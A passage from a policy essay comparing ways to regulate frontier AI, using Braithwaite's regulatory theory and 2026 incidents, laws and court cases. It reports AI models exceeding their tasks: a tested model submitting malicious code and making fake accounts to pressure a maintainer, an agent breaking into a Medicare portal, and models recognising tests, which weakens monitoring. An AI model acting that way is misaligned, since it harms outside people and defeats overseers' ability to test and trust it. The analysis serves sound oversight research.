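This depends heavily on the government's own tests. If officials cannot tell a good regulator from a lenient one, developers have a strong incentive to choose the lenient one. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need considerable expertise to do this, and that each market must be big enough to support several regulators. The second condition looks hard to meet for frontier models because only a few companies build them. A private regulator that lost one client might lose much of its income.

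The scheme could suit countries that disagree. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for equal treatment of different groups. Some audit the training data, some run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of ordinary people. Country A licenses all seven, while country B rejects the panels and country C rejects the data audits. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, and no government has to accept another's rules.

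Clark's position gives him an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic would choose and pay its own regulator. But he and Hadfield published a first version of the idea in December 2019, before Anthropic existed, when he worked at OpenAI. Anthropic's own lobbying has taken a different form. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft that the company had circulated in Congress to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. That is a reason to examine who benefits from the details of a regulatory market, though it does not show that the idea is bad.

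Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a similar but voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would again authorise and oversee private bodies, but AI companies could decide whether to join. A company that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Ball's scheme therefore works only if companies are afraid of being sued, whereas Hadfield and Clark's requires legislators who are willing to compel companies to take part. By Braithwaite's reasoning, the protection from lawsuits is a drawback because it takes away one way for injured people to challenge a powerful firm.

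Parts of the idea have already reached government. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent organisations to test models, but only officials can block a model. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

Braithwaite's work discusses private regulators and firms that pay for their own audits. Hadfield and Clark cite some of this work, but they present their model as an advance on "enforced self-regulation", Braithwaite's 1982 term for an arrangement in which a company writes its own rules and an agency approves and enforces them. In their model, an independent firm chooses the methods, rather than the company itself. Braithwaite puts more trust in public audits, whereas Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on the government's power over licences.

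### Supervised self-regulation

People who favour this approach start from the premise that people outside the companies know very little. Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), compare two ways to write a requirement. A principle might require only that a system be safe, while a rule might require the developer to test for a particular ability by a particular method. Rules are easier for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A principle can still apply when the technology changes, but somebody has to judge whether each company has met it.

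Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles, watching closely how companies apply them, and building up the regulator's skills as quickly as possible. The principles should be turned into rules as the risks become clearer and good practice becomes established. They assume that the risks are still poorly understood, that safety methods are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. If a safety test becomes well established, the case for leaving it to the company's judgement weakens.

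Braithwaite's comparison of Australian and American nursing homes supports the starting point. The American homes also show a danger of the later stage, which is that rules can keep multiplying long after they have stopped helping.

California has gone furthest with this approach in the United States. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a disclosure law, SB 53, a year later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to avoid both the risk of locking in bad rules by acting early and the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. Officials can check that evidence and use it to write better laws later.

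As passed in 2025, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

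The state laws are meant to produce early evidence, so it is odd that they define an incident so narrowly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that they generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but many other near misses would not count.

SB 53 is a form of meta-regulation, since the state supervises the company's own safety system, but it lacks the severe sanctions at the top of Braithwaite's regulatory pyramid. The state cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has the full duties. Singer and colleagues want California to go further by getting better at evaluating models and making sure that it learns of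 serious incidents.

The people who work on such laws also move between the institutions involved. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the paper, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, went to the California office that receives the incident reports. Such moves can give a regulator knowledge it lacks, but they can also lead it to adopt the companies' point of view.

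New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, might have overridden all three laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The European Union combines self-regulation with stronger powers. Its AI Act puts legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. They must normally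 also bring in independent evaluators. Meta lawfully refused to sign, but companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

The Act gave the Commission power from August 2026 to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Europe's pyramid therefore has upper levels that California's lacks. But California makes companies publish their frameworks, while under the European code companies send the full documents to the regulator and the public may see only summaries. The campaigners and rival auditors whom Braithwaite relies on would therefore have less information in Europe.

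Most of these laws define whom they cover by the computing power used to train a model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue for regulating the company instead. Developers keep finding ways to improve a model without a larger training run, so a threshold based on computing power can soon miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones. Some risks also come from the company as a whole, such as those from weak security or from how it uses unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulation could apply to companies that meet a trigger such as a very large annual budget for AI research and development.

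The FRONTIER Act moved partly in this direction. The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), kept a computing threshold but tied the heavier duties to spending on AI over 36 months. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, reports that the threshold for a "large" developer is $1 billion of such spending plus $50 million in revenue. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, register, and pass an independent audit each year. Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argued that this would spare smaller firms unnecessary red tape.

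Regulating the company fits Braithwaite's theory well. He built his methods around the relationship between an inspector and a firm, where the inspector learns over many visits whether the managers can be trusted. An AI developer has that kind of record, but a model it replaces after a few months does not.

### Competition law and public power

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, thinks the other camps accept the companies' size too readily. In *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that a few firms dominate AI because they control the data and computing power that everybody else needs. An audit can reveal a fault in a particular system, but it leaves this control in place. It may even strengthen that control if the companies help define the tests, pay the testers and then use a pass as proof that the public has nothing to worry about.

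These critics want strong public regulation, with clear bans on some uses of AI and the burden on companies to prove that a product is safe. They oppose a partnership in which the state depends on the industry's knowledge and gradually adopts its view of the problem. AI Now's later report *Artificial Power* (2025) also points to organised workers, who can bargain over how an employer uses AI without waiting for a regulator.

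In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe how the economic side could work. They treat AI as a chain that runs from chips and cloud computing to models and the products built on them. A company that is powerful at one stage can favour its own business at the next, for example by giving its own models better access to computing power than rival models get. The law could forbid a firm to own both businesses, or make it serve all customers on equal terms. Governments could also provide computing power themselves, giving researchers and new companies an alternative to the large companies.

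Braithwaite describes how large firms have lobbied for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which supports the suspicion behind this view. A spending threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act reduces the problem, because newcomers avoid the costs until they are big, but it does nothing about the advantages the biggest firms already have. The sceptics' wish for several independent sources of power is also close to his ideal of non-domination, and public computing would achieve some of what he hoped open source would.

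Braithwaite has limited faith in competition law because America's early attack on cartels was followed by mergers. He also sees large firms as useful targets for regulation. An AI industry with thirty frontier developers instead of a handful would be less able to dictate to governments, but it would need many more evaluators, and each developer would be under more pressure to release models quickly.

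## Where the views part, and what the evidence shows

The four views rest on different guesses about facts. Supporters of licensing expect officials to learn enough about a model to judge it, and supporters of supervised self-regulation expect companies to give officials that information. Advocates of regulatory markets expect auditors to report honestly on the companies that pay them, which the AI Now Institute's researchers doubt. The incidents and court cases of 2026 provide some evidence on each guess, though most of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic.

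### Can officials learn what they need to know?

The best evidence that they can comes from Britain, where the government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI tests leading models before and after release, and companies use the results to strengthen their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems.

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, the model submitted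 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm followed.

Officials therefore saw dangerous behaviour first-hand, but their own test had also exposed outsiders to it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October, the institute had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its work. The institute also relies on companies to cooperate, and says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

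Australia's government learned much less, and much later. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was using an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

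OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

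The delay came to 92 days, mostly because OpenAI did not yet know what its own agent had done. Up to 54 days passed before the company recorded the breach, another 29 before it sent the email, and the last nine within the Australian government. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, like California's, would have saved about two weeks, but California's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded this one.

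Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests. It found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, but missed a fourth, from January. Staff found that one in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review can evidently help a company find incidents it has missed, even before the reviewer reads anything.

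The Australian government now plans a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. Officials are also considering making it a crime for a developer not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. That offence would address the 54 days better than a reporting deadline, because it would give a company a reason to watch its agents as they work. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine, asked where the government would find people able to do the testing.

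Employees could also shorten the delay, if they can speak up without too much risk to themselves. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an OpenAI engineer who wanted to warn the Australian government in August would probably have had to rely on another law. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI staff more broadly. It would compensate them for retaliation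 but would not reward them for reporting.

Qui tam-style rewards exist or have been proposed only in neighbouring areas. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in larger cases, but an unsafe model concerns it only if the company misled investors. OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in 2024 that the company's agreements made them give up their right to such payments. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips.

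Extending whistleblower rewards to AI safety would require bigger fines as well as a new law. A share of 15 to 30 per cent of California's largest fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, which is not much for an engineer who may never work at a frontier AI company again.

Inspectors could estimate how many serious incidents go unreported by auditing a random sample of internal agent logs at several companies. If they found hardly any, company reports and pre-release tests might be enough. If they found many, that would strengthen the case for placing government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes.

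### Is there a credible top to the pyramid?

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for the companies that matter most. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion that year, or $1 million about every 40 minutes. The European maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would come to about $12 billion for Alphabet and $390 million for OpenAI.

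Even the European fine can fall into the deterrence trap. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue costs a company 0.3 per cent on average. If a new model brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, and skipping a safety test lets the company sell it a month sooner, the extra month is worth about 0.8 per cent of annual revenue, before costs. A company that cared only about money would skip the test unless it feared something worse than the fine, such as an order to withdraw the model.

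The United States government has shown that it will use a heavy sanction against a leading AI company, though not for ignoring limits, which is what a safety regulator would normally punish. In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defence work. The company was in trouble for insisting on limits, having refused to drop its concerns that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

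Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which ruled differently. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in late August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation". CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge held that the administration had punished Anthropic for protected speech and barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

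A month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

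The California court described the kind of arbitrary power that Braithwaite's ideal of non-domination condemns, while the appeals court thought the government's fear was reasonable. Anthropic could at least contest the decision in court, but the first judgment took about six months, and a smaller company might not have been able to wait that long. A government that can block a model on safety grounds could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, so the proposed powers need clear grounds and quick appeals.

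The designation also provides little evidence about whether a safety sanction would work. A company that loses a customer, even one as large as the Pentagon, can still sell to everyone else, and Anthropic kept releasing new models. A better test would be an order to withdraw a popular model after a safety breach. If the government kept the order in place despite customers' complaints, and the courts upheld it on the evidence, other companies would have reason to believe the next threat.

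### Does outside oversight inform, or turn into ritual or capture?

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Lobbying for a good rule is therefore not capture, nor is a bad rule that industry did not influence. The definition covers companies that weaken rules as well as those that use strict rules to keep out competitors.

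Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about AI companies' influence on policy in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others or supply the standards that regulators adopt. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators, ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information that governments lack. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favour some goals too heavily over others.

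The interviews identify plausible routes to capture, but they cannot show how often capture happens. The sample was small, with seventeen people, none of whom spoke for the industry. Most of the opinions also predate the incidents and bills of 2026. A stronger study would compare successive drafts of a law with what companies asked for, then check whether the changes hurt the public.

Such a study could examine the dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. The draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next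 Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Offering legislators a draft bill is advocacy, and a good way to set the agenda. It is not yet capture under the two-part definition, because Congress has not passed the draft. Critics got the company to retreat on one point within days, which is the kind of check on a powerful firm that Braithwaite hopes campaigners will provide. They could do this only because somebody leaked the document.

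Private evaluators can face pressure even when they have no fee to lose, because they may depend on the company for access. METR (2026) assessed without pay whether Mythos 5.2 could speed up AI research, but it relied on Anthropic for access and some of the information. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can judge the arrangement for themselves. Its later assessment of AI research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information.

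Outside scrutiny sometimes changes a company's stated judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cyber tests. Anthropic still released the model. The new rating may have been correct and the release justified, but an assessment that could never delay a release would be a ritual. A public record of models that companies held back or altered because of an outside finding would help show whether such assessments are more than that.

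Even an honest and independent evaluator may get misleading results if the model can recognise a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 per cent of cases. This does not prove that the model behaved differently. But when AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often and also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether they would also attack less often outside a test.

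Anthropic has tried to measure whether such suspicion matters, using tools that examine a model's internal workings. It found that in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, awareness of a test was connected to something Mythos 5.2 chose to do. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

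Nursing-home staff can also behave better while an inspector is in the building, so Braithwaite's answer was to talk to the people who are there every day. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor a model during real work, which companies commonly do by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Researchers could check the value of inspections by suppressing a model's awareness of being tested and seeing whether it misbehaves more. They could also compare its test results with its record in use. A large gap would mean that inspectors are certifying how the model acts when it thinks it is being watched.

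### Does persuasion first suit harms that cannot be undone?

Braithwaite would begin with a conversation even at a nuclear plant that has flouted safety rules. Supporters of requiring approval before an AI model is released worry that the damage may be permanent by the time a regulator talks to the company, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a biological weapon that someone made with its help.

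The nuclear example supports persuasion less than it first appears to. In the United States, nobody may operate a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also keeps resident inspectors at the plants. The conversation Braithwaite describes therefore takes place after the state has approved the design and while its own staff are on site. He is describing how to respond to a breach, not how to decide whether an activity should start, so a regulator could require approval before release and still deal with most later breaches by talking.

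It is harder to tell whether approval would prevent enough harm to justify its cost. Suppose that one release in 1,000 would otherwise lead to an irreversible disaster, and that testing catches half of these. Approval then prevents one disaster in every 2,000 releases, so it is worth having if a disaster costs more than 2,000 times as much as testing and delaying one model. If models behave well because they recognise the test, and testing catches only one dangerous model in ten, the threshold rises to 10,000 times. A pandemic as costly as Covid-19 could exceed even that, but a breach like the Medicare one would fall far short of 2,000 times. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and people often disagree about approval because they estimate them differently.

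The events of 2026 give some support to regulating by persuasion. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach and offered to brief its security staff. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. Companies might have disclosed less if they had expected immediate prosecution, which is Braithwaite's main reason for keeping threats in the background.

But the Medicare agent broke into the portal within about an hour, before dawn, and the Australian government could not have talked to anyone at OpenAI in time. Persuasion could only make the next incident less likely. That is enough when a company can repair the damage from the first incident, but not when the harm is irreversible. Approval before release would not have stopped this breach either, because the agent was for internal use. Only a check before internal use, such as the SAFE AI Act's,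 might have caught it.

Records of near misses would help to settle the matter. If serious failures usually follow smaller ones, and companies fix the cause after a warning, a regulator can safely start by talking to the company. The known incidents of 2026 mostly fit this pattern, since they did limited damage, but they are weak evidence about disasters. A dangerous ability could appear suddenly in a new model, with no smaller failure beforehand to learn from.
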